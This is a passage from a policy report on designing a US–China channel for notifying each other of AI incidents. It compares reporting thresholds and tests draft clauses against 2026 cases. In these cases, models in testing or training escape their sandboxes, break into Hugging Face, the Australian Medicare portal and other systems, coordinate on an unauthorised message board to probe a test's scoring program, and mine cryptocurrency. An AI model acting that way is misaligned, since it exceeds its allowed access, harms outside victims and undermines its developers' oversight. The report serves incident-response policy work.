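The lower figures would also cover a lot of ordinary crime. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions a fraud in which criminals used AI to steal $25.6 million. The loss was 128 times the proposed limit, but the police could handle it, and no government was likely to mistake it for an attack. The unsigned proposal also does not require an incident to affect the other country.

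Financial regulation offers a middle course. Under the European rules that Gomez and colleagues describe, the criteria for a serious computer incident include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000. A firm can check each criterion, and an event that meets several is plainly more serious than one that meets only one. The cost limit is lower than the unsigned proposal's $200,000, so that figure is not absurd in itself. But a figure that low would suit a domestic regulator with staff to sort through many reports better than a channel between two rival governments.

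A more basic weakness of any harm threshold is that the harm may become clear too late. Nobody can add up a billion dollars of damage in the first few hours. A developer may also detect the theft of its model's weights but never learn what the thief does with them. An hour's interruption at a hospital is easier to measure, but by the end of that hour the country's government may already suspect an attack. A harm threshold would therefore work better as a backstop, so that an accident above it always calls for a notice but a smaller one can still qualify on other grounds.

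### Danger to the other country

In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, governments meeting in Vienna agreed on a threshold for reporting nuclear accidents. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could matter for safety in another country. The threshold does not depend on harm, so a government does not have to wait for anyone to fall ill or for material to escape.

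The convention covers private companies' facilities as well as the state's. Its list starts with "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and includes the use of radioactive isotopes in research. Unlike the American–Soviet naval rules, the convention therefore makes a government responsible for reporting what its companies do, and an AI agreement needs to do the same.

When an accident qualifies, the government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, location. It then promptly sends further details and updates them. It need only share the data it has at the time, and a provisional explanation is enough because the details include the "assumed or established cause". It must also answer an affected country's questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, a duty that the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents lacked. Each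 government must keep a contact point available at all times.

The convention also addresses two problems that an AI channel would face. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence, so a government can protect a company's secrets by marking them confidential. Governments may also report nuclear accidents that fall outside the convention's definition, but they don't have to.

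The threshold for nuclear accidents, a release that "may" reach another country, is harder to copy for AI. Engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a damaged reactor will release, and meteorologists can forecast where the wind will carry it. Nobody can make a comparable forecast for an escaped AI agent. Once the agent is on the internet, it "may" reach any country, so the same wording would cover every such escape. Before that point, a company could argue that the agent was unlikely to get out. Drafters could avoid the need for a forecast by basing the threshold on whether the agent has gained access to a computer outside its developer's control.

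The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), divide the judgement into smaller parts. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, which forms Annex 2 of the regulations, has four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
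- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must report an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. Otherwise, its officials wait and reassess the event when they have more information. A country must report any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the answers. Governments have 48 hours to assess urgent reports. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* then requires them to notify WHO of a qualifying event within 24 hours of the assessment. Three days can therefore pass before a notice is due, which would be slow if the incident involved an AI agent that was still running.

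The four-question test has two features worth borrowing. The result does not depend on any single uncertain answer, and the cause does not have to be known. Gomez and colleagues note that the health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. They left intent out of their own framework because responders can rarely establish it early on.

The fourth question is about how other governments will react. An AI version could be whether the other government might mistake the event for an attack. The table applies such a test to three invented cases.

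| Question | Model under test breaks into a foreign hospital | Model escapes its sandbox but stays in the company's data centre | Foreign X-ray program gradually misses more tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the harm be serious? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was the behaviour unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has it affected the other country, or is it about to? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Might the other government suspect an attack? | Yes | No | No |
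| Result if two answers must be yes | Notice | No notice; reassess | Notice |

The test excludes the contained escape unless someone later finds evidence that the model got further. It also calls for an urgent notice about the X-ray program, which does not need one. The questions would therefore work only if the text first limited incidents to sudden events, as Karson and Koh's definition does. Officials could still disagree about what is "serious", but a grave event would fall outside the duty to notify only if they disagreed about most of the questions.

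### Events that always count

Gomez and Machado's framework has a short list, like WHO's list of diseases, and tests for events that are not on it. Assessors work through eight criteria in order, then escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of how well each criterion would suit a US–China channel.

| Criterion | What assessors ask | Use in a US–China channel |
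|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's role | Was AI a cause, and how certain is that? | Ask only whether AI may have been involved, or early notices will be impossible |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude the subject, such as military use? | State any exclusions in the text, since the framework proposes none |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone take its weights? Has its developer lost control? | A duty officer could apply the list quickly, if it had clear definitions |
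| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? | Useful for repeated small intrusions |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Useful as a backstop, because severity is often unclear at first |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? | Useful when one government needs the other to act |
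| 7. Irreversible harm | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | Relevant to stolen weights, which nobody can recall |
| 8. Near miss | Has a narrowly avoided incident exposed a weakness that others may share? | Better suited to routine exchanges than to urgent notices |

The third criterion most resembles a list of notifiable diseases. It does not require confirmed harm, but its three entries need different amounts of work before a channel could use them. A company can usually describe the copying of its weights in concrete terms. The test for "loss of control" could be whether the model is running on machines that its developer cannot switch off. Help with weapons is the vaguest entry, since a model could give a curious student a dangerous answer without anyone planning an attack.

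In Gomez and colleagues' trial of the framework on ten incidents, assessors escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the five was an espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, an AI programming tool from Anthropic. Escalating it is reasonable for a general international response, but in a US–China channel, Washington would be telling Beijing about an operation that Beijing may have ordered. A list of event types would therefore still need an exclusion for attacks by states.

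An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was among the discarded incidents because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A strict test of AI's role would exclude an unexplained intrusion for the same reason. It can also be unclear which government should report an incident. One alert concerned a programming agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so no government could have known that it was responsible for reporting the attack.

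The trial also casts doubt on severity scales. Gomez and colleagues escalated the wave of fake images and the psychological harm to chatbot users as grouped incidents, yet they report that neither reached level 4 in any category of harm when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding these scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale. Other assessors might have decided differently, a limitation that Gomez and colleagues acknowledge for the method in general.

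They conclude that triggers depend on agreed definitions, and that definitions are of little use without data. Two governments cannot score a type of harm they have not defined, and nobody can tell whether an event has passed the threshold if nobody holds the necessary records. Some of the Russian influence campaigns in the trial left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors found them.

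This objection is serious for a channel that tries to cover every kind of harm, but less so for a narrow one, because the framework worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role. An intrusion by a model also leaves network records at both the developer and the victim.

### When a government gains by giving notice

Even a clear threshold may not persuade a government to reveal an embarrassing accident. A simple model illustrates the choice. It assumes that a government considers only its own interests, and that it will give notice when:

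**p × r × L > C**

Here p is the chance that the other government will misread the event if it receives no notice, and r is the share of that risk a notice would remove. L is the loss from a misreading, for instance if the other government retaliated with a cyberattack. C is the harm from disclosure, including lost secrets and embarrassment. L and C use the same unit, such as millions of dollars. All the figures in the table are invented, and L is fixed at 1,000.

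| Case | p | r | p × r × L | C | Does the government gain by giving notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test breaks into a foreign hospital | 0.05 | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Model escapes its sandbox but reaches nothing outside | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Hospital case, with a recipient who distrusts the sender | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Hospital case, where the notice would expose a secret model | 0.05 | 0.5 | 25 | 30 | No |

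If r is 0.5 and C is 10, the government gains by giving notice when the chance of a misreading is above 2 per cent. The contained escape is far below that threshold because the other government has seen nothing it could misread.

In the last two rows, a government could have good reason to stay silent about a serious accident. A notice that the recipient does not believe removes little of the danger. Routine messages that turn out to be accurate could make later ones more believable. The harm from disclosure, C, is easier to change because it depends on what the notice says. Omitting the model's abilities might lower C from 30 to 10.

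Under this model, financial damage is also a poor measure of when to call, because a large loss with an obvious cause may carry almost no risk of a misreading. Suppose instead that an escaped AI briefly entered a missile-warning network and damaged nothing. A misreading could then be dangerous enough to put L at 100,000. Even with p at 0.001, the benefit of a notice would be 50, five times the cost. The threshold should therefore take account of which systems the AI has reached as well as the damage it has done.

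Reciprocity and shared learning could change the result for contained incidents. A notice from Washington might make Beijing more willing to send one later, and both sides could learn about faults that Chinese models may also have. Together, these benefits would have to be worth more than 9.5 to justify a full notice about the contained escape in the table. If the drawbacks of a vulnerability notice came to 1, shared learning would need to be worth only a little more than that to justify sending one.

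The model leaves out the possibility that an early notice might help the hospital's engineers restore its computers and protect patients. Most of that benefit goes to the other country, so a government that thinks only of itself will give it too little weight. This is a good reason to make notices compulsory when an AI model has reached the other country. The model also treats a country as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company bears much of the embarrassment while the whole country benefits from avoiding a crisis, so the company may keep quiet about an accident that its government would want to report.

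A notice could also do harm by arousing suspicion in a government that had not detected an intrusion. Silence would be risky too, since that government might find the intrusion later and ask why nobody had mentioned it.

### What developers must tell their governments

A government can only report incidents it knows about. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main American reporting duties come from California and New York law. The table compares these with the European and Chinese rules.

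| Place | What developers report | Deadline | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not excluded, but the harm threshold leaves out most incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a law with nearly identical text to California's | 72 hours | Probably much the same as in California |
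| European Union | Serious incidents, under the AI Act and a voluntary code for general-purpose models | Under the code, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Doubtful: most definitions in the Act require harm, and one of its main reporting duties covers only systems on the market |
| China | Illegal content, under a binding rule; non-binding guidelines cover ten types of security incident | A draft of the general cybersecurity rules set one hour for critical incidents | Mostly not: the binding rule on generative AI covers services for the public |

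California's law does not exclude training. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use, and the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. But the law may not cover the early part of a training run. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer could argue that a model still below that figure does not count.

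The bigger obstacle is the amount of harm required. California's law requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. If thieves used a stolen model to cause $500 million in damage without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it. Gomez and colleagues say the duty also covers thefts that cause property damage, but they quote the broader definition from the law's whistleblower section.

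The only trigger that does not require actual harm is a model's deception of its developer. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, companies do not otherwise have to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the reports, about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk.

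The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in California's reporting rules. The models responsible included one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to KQED. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local). The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, a blog post (Goryachev 2026), reports that OpenAI asked the state later in August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation.

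Suppose an American company's model, still in testing, broke into a Chinese hospital's computer network and a patient died. The company could wait 15 days before telling the Office of Emergency Services, unless it found that more people were in imminent danger. The office could then pass the report to the federal government but would not have to, and it would first have to consider trade secrets and national security. If the hospital lost its records and nobody was hurt, the company would usually have no duty to report. In either case, the Chinese government could ask about the incident long before the US government had any information to share.

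New York's 72-hour deadline would shorten the wait, but the law does not take effect until January 2027. The EU's code sets an even shorter deadline of two days for damage to critical infrastructure, so an American company that follows it might have to tell European officials about an accident 13 days before it had to tell California. The code also does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and a US–China channel could adopt the same rule.

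China's rules would not clearly cover the reverse case, in which a Chinese company's unreleased model breaks into an American hospital. The 2023 rules require providers to report illegal content, but a break-in produces none. Guidelines from September 2025 do cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. They would help officials describe an event, but they are advice for companies that provide AI services. Zhang and colleagues observe that China's AI regulation deals mainly with harmful content and security problems. The general cybersecurity rules might still apply, since a break-in is a cybersecurity incident whatever caused it.

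### Whether the agencies could use the reports

Officials also have to understand a report well enough to decide whether to notify the other country. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test advanced models mostly have no power to require anything, while the agencies with that power mostly lack the specialised knowledge.

CAISI is the clearest American example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate advanced models, but they do so voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. Its position has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Officials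 could then learn that a model exists, which would help them interpret an accident, but giving access for testing does not oblige a company to report accidents.

China's Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, and several ministries and security agencies have their own responsibilities, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. If the United States asked whether an intrusion was consistent with an escaped model, the foreign ministry would have to find someone who could answer.

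Karson and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff. The State Department would lead for the United States, with help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so it has experience staffing a line for routine notices. Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that the governments should start on the channel anyway because reporting systems could take too long to mature.

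Setting up the contact points and message format early makes sense. Promising prompt notices before companies are required to supply the information would be risky, because the first missed notice could look like concealment. The health regulations require each country to maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks as well as to report them. An AI agreement could similarly require each government to have a domestic reporting rule in force before the duty to notify begins.

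Such a rule would need a lower threshold than the channel's. A company might have to tell its government whenever a model gained unauthorised access to an outside computer during training, testing or internal use, or after release. Officials would then decide whether the event had affected the other country. This is better than asking a company to judge diplomatic consequences, and it would let officials notice when several companies had reported similar small intrusions.

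*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few systems succeed at both learning from accidents and punishing the companies responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. CAISI's lack of regulatory power could therefore be an advantage if companies sent it the technical details. The law would still need to require companies to report the basic facts, since they could otherwise withhold their most embarrassing accidents.

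Governments should not rely on developers alone to report incidents. In American aviation, one study estimated that official systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. For AI, cloud providers and victims could report some of the incidents that developers do not, and California already accepts reports from the public. A hospital might report an incident to Washington before a foreign developer had noticed that its model was missing.

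Finally, the text has to specify when the deadline starts. If it runs from when a government learns of an incident, a government can delay its notices by keeping its domestic reporting rules weak. If it runs from the developer's discovery, each government has a reason to make its companies report quickly. A 24-hour limit could then give the company 12 hours to inform its government and the government another 12 hours to send a short first notice, marking the cause as unknown if necessary.

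## Testing three draft scopes on the incidents of 2026

A 24-hour deadline helps only if the text covers the incident. Developers have published enough about several recent accidents to roughly test whether a draft would cover them. The best-documented ones did not cross between the United States and China, so the test treats each victim as if it were in the other country. For example, if an American company's model broke into an Australian portal, the question is whether the United States would have had to tell China about the same break-in at a Chinese portal.

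### Three draft clauses

Each clause would require a short first notice within 24 hours of the developer's discovery, even if the cause was still unknown.

- Clause A (serious harm): a government gives notice when an AI system from its country has killed or seriously injured someone in the other country, interrupted an essential service there for more than six hours, or caused more than $10 million in damage.
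- Clause B (access, control and theft): a government gives notice when an AI system from its country has entered a computer, account or private store of data in the other country without the operator's permission. It also gives notice when such a system is running where its developer cannot promptly stop it, or when someone has copied a model's weights without authorisation. The amount of harm doesn't matter.
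- Clause C (near misses as well): a government gives notice of everything in clause B. It also reports any event inside a developer's training or testing that exposed a serious weakness and could have led to one of the events in clause B.

The figures in clause A are invented. They lie between the $200,000 and $1 billion limits discussed earlier.

| Case | Stage | What the AI reached | Known harm | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
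|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Testing | Production servers, passwords and keys, private code | Theft of private data; compromised servers | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | To the victim on 20 July; to the public on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | Training and testing | Internal files, credentials, unpublished statistics | No sign of access to patients' records | 19 June 2026 | 11 or 12 August | To the agency on 10 September; to the public on 24 September |
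| Anthropic's tests | Testing | Three organisations | Harmful software ran on 15 systems; wider effects unclear | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI's September run | Training | An outside chatbot | None reported | 20 September 2026 | In time to stop the run | By 25 September |
| ROME | Training | An outside network address | Wasted computing power | Undated | After a firewall alert | In a paper at the end of 2025 |

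### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and a research model not intended for release. On 8 July some of the agents reached the public internet, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of the platform's production "workers", which process users' datasets. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

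The agents seem to have had a much narrower aim than espionage, although the attack would look like espionage from the outside. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Hugging Face's engineers could hardly have guessed this aim from their server logs.

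Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July led its staff to suspect a connection to the incident, and they told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and updated the announcement on 29 July and 26 August as the investigation progressed.

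Clause B would have required a notice by 21 July, ten days after the agents entered the servers. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent several of those days investigating an attack that Washington could not explain either. Clause A would probably not have applied, because the known effects were stolen data and compromised servers rather than injuries or a long interruption of an essential service.

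Clause C could have produced an earlier notice. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 June agents in a test took control of an internal server that supplied software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The server stopped working on 4 July. Staff then found the intrusion, took the server offline and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

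A notice based on the June alert would have been due by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in. But someone would have had to recognise the alert as serious, and the staff on call did not. A notice after the server failed would have been due by 6 July, five days before the break-in, but it would have described a problem inside OpenAI without pointing to Hugging Face. OpenAI's report to the software's maker on 6 July resembled the vulnerability notices proposed earlier for contained incidents. It did not prevent the break-in, because the agents then found a different flaw.

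On 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform. This was unauthorised use of other people's accounts, so clause B would have covered it 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. An internal OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access at around the same time. If OpenAI had investigated fully, a notice under clause B could have named Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, so the notice would have warned of similar behaviour rather than the same operation.

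OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that is right, a government using the full 24 hours might have sent its notice as the attack was starting, and stopping the test would have helped far more than the notice.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament in November, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare statistics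 portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, which is consistent with American time.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion when it searched its earlier training and testing runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the event by 12 August, according to Information Age, while Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the intrusion on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

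By the Australian dates, OpenAI's email came 83 days after the intrusion. The company did not know about it for the first 54 days, then took another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Clause B would have required a notice by 13 August, 28 days earlier than the email. That notice would still have arrived eight weeks after the intrusion, because a notice rule cannot make a company detect an accident sooner.

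Better monitoring can shorten the first part of the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. According to Infobae, he said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

The Medicare case, which Clause A would have missed, also shows that harm is a poor guide to political importance. Services Australia initially marked the impact as "low", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. Yet he raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered an urgent review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering mandatory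 reporting deadlines for AI incidents and exploring legal protection for companies that disclose near misses.

OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian government sites, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes. They reveal some problems with the wording of clause B:

- In New South Wales, a model used a public crime-mapping tool, and the system returned internal settings and logs.
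- In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. It is unclear whether the data should have been accessible.
- At the national health institute, agents downloaded apparently public material. Their separate attempts to get past access controls failed.

The text should therefore specify that finding a working key does not count as permission, and that data is private if its operator did not mean to publish it. The failed attempts are harder to deal with because they would fall only under clause C, yet the institute might see them in its logs and think a foreign government was probing its defences. Clause B could include repeated attempts to enter a government system or critical infrastructure, without requiring a notice for every blocked request to an ordinary website.

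### Anthropic's tests, a September training run and a Chinese case

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package published by one model had run on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Clause B covers these breaches. Clause A might cover them if the package had done expensive damage, but the number of affected systems is not a measure of cost.

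On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent exceeded what its developer allowed, but a public chatbot answers questions from almost anyone. Clause B depends on whether the outside system's operator gave permission, so it probably would not apply, but Clause C would. The chatbot's operator may have seen nothing unusual, and if so, its government would have had nothing to misinterpret.

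*Let It Flow*, a technical paper published at the end of 2025 by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a similar problem with an agent called ROME. The team reports that during training the agent opened a connection to an outside address and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The staff first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder. Clause C would cover the event. Clause B would apply only if the agent had used the machine it connected to without the owner's permission, or if the developer could not promptly stop the agent.

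The Tencent agents described earlier raise the same question about permission. Clause B would also need to cover models that a company is testing but another developer made.

### Which clause covers which case

| Case | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | When a notice would have been due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Yes | B: 21 July, ten days after the break-in. C: possibly 28 June or 6 July, before it happened |
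| Medicare portal | No | Yes | Yes | B and C: 13 August, 55 days after the intrusion |
| Anthropic's tests | Unclear | Yes | Yes | B and C: no later than 31 July, about three months or more after the earliest tests |
| OpenAI's September run | No | Probably not | Yes | C: 21 September, if OpenAI noticed the event the same day |
| ROME | No | Unclear | Yes | C: within a day of the developer's discovery, but the dates are unknown |

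Clause A does not clearly cover any of the five incidents, though it could still serve as a fallback. Clause B covers the three in which a model entered somebody else's systems, which are the most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Clause C adds two incidents where that danger was much lower, and a chance of earlier warning about the Hugging Face incident.

Clause C would also produce many more notices. OpenAI's report describes four events between 8 May and 5 July: a failed attempt to reach the internet, an unauthorised message board, an agent takeover of the package server, and the discovery of that takeover after the server failed. An official could treat these as four near misses or as one continuing problem. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email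 agency*. Some might also have qualified, depending on how serious the weakness was.

OpenAI's publication system is a poor guide to which cases governments need first. Under the framework it published with those reports, OpenAI puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. That may make sense for public announcements, because publishing an unrepaired flaw could help criminals. A confidential government channel can send these cases first, since the affected country may already be investigating them.

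Clause B therefore performs best on these cases, but the results mainly support the part about unauthorised access and leave much of the clause untested. There are only five cases, and four come from two American companies. None involved a confirmed theft of weights, and developers stopped the models once they understood what was happening.

The cases also include only those that companies discovered and chose, or felt obliged, to disclose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025, so it may find more. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. Companies that have not searched their records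 could look safer than they are.

Outsiders have confirmed some of the facts. Services Australia verified the flaw in its portal, and OpenAI says that Hugging Face's own investigation found traces of OpenAI's systems. METR's access was unusually good but limited. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, and it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though it called those agents "often-unreliable".

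### A first notice for the Medicare case

If the statistics portal had belonged to a Chinese health agency and clause B had been in force, Washington would have had to send a notice by 13 August. The draft below assumes that OpenAI already knew most of what it put in its email of 10 September.

> This is our first notice, dated 13 August 2026. The cause is still under investigation. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. local time on 19 June, an AI model entered your health agency's medicine statistics portal without permission. An American company was testing the model, which it has not released. The company had asked the model to research public spending on medicines and says it did not intend the model to enter the portal. The model ran commands on the server, read internal files and settings, and created at least one file. The company has found no evidence so far that the model read patients' records.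 We do not yet know whether it copied passwords or access keys, whether it entered other systems in your country, or whether any copy of the model still has internet access. We ask that you preserve the server's logs and replace any passwords and keys stored there. The company's engineers are ready to help the portal's operators find and repair the flaw. Our duty officer can be reached at any hour on the number below, and we will send an update by 16 August.

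The notice includes the time, the affected system, what the model did and what the recipient should do next. It mentions the research task because this explains why a model was looking at medicine statistics and because disclosing it does the company little harm.

It withholds the names of the company and the model, and the model's size, abilities and training method. The portal's operators would learn the company's name when its engineers called, but the name would not have to circulate through several Chinese ministries. Only the people repairing the flaw would receive its technical description.

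The sentence about passwords and keys comes from an error in the real case. In its first email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Services Australia repeated this in a document for its minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the intrusion. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* quotes OpenAI's revised account that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics".

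The first statement may have been an honest account of an unfinished review, but an agency that relied on it could have left stolen passwords in use. A first notice should list important facts that are still unknown and ask the recipient to take simple precautions without waiting for answers. If OpenAI had known less in August, Washington could have left out most of the second paragraph. The date, the portal and a contact number would have been enough for the agency to start searching its logs. Kwon said at the inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

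The company should also contact the victim directly, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. Otherwise a warning would have to pass through two governments before reaching the victim's engineers. Even one government can be slow, as in Australia, where the national AI Safety Institute was first told nine days after OpenAI's email.

### What the follow-up would ask

Officials would ask the urgent questions first and ask about causes later. The deadlines in the table are suggestions, except the last, which follows the U.S. Navy's limit for full reports on incidents at sea.

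| Deadline | Question | What the sender could provide |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Does any copy of the model still have internet access? | Written confirmation from the developer |
| One day | Which network addresses did it use, and when? | A list to compare with the portal's logs |
| Three days | What did it copy, and where is the material now? | File names and confirmation of deletion |
| Three days | Did it enter, or try to enter, other systems in the country? | A list of the systems it contacted |
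| 15 working days | Did anyone tell it to enter the portal? | The wording of the task and extracts from the model's records |
| 15 working days | Why did the company take eight weeks to discover the intrusion? | A summary of the monitoring failure and the repairs |

In the real case, the review that found the Medicare intrusion also identified activity on the other three Australian sites in mid-August, so Washington could have added them in its first update.

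The question about instructions matters most for attribution and is the hardest to answer convincingly. The American government could disclose a harmless-looking task and withhold a secret order. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires researchers to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Washington would not give Chinese officials that much access to an unreleased American model.

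Outside researchers could instead work at the company and publish a summary after the company removes trade secrets. METR's report states whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and summaries for a channel could do the same. But Beijing might not trust an American organisation that the company had invited, so network addresses and times would probably be more persuasive in the first days. Services Australia, for example, used its own logs to check that the model had done only what OpenAI reported.

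The two governments would also have to discuss publicity. On 18 September, an Australian minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach first. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A foreign government's veto over an American company's announcements would be unacceptable in Washington and could delay warnings to other victims. A promise to share the text of an announcement a day before publication would be easier to keep and would give Chinese officials time to correct a mistake or prepare their own statement.

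## What is gained and lost by limiting the channel to operational safety

A notice like the one for the Medicare break-in deals with operational safety, which means preventing and handling accidents. It tells the other government what a model did and how to limit the damage. Several experts want the US–China channel to cover only operational safety. Others think a channel that narrow would fail in the worst emergencies or do nothing about the larger dangers of AI. A channel limited to operational safety would exclude four subjects.

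| Excluded subject | A message the channel's staff would turn away | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capabilities | Beijing asks Washington to stop a company from training better hacking models | The AI dialogue, or the two leaders |
| Export controls | Beijing complains about American rules on advanced chips | Economic talks |
| Blame for attacks | Washington accuses Chinese spies of using a model to break into a power grid | Diplomats, or the two leaders |
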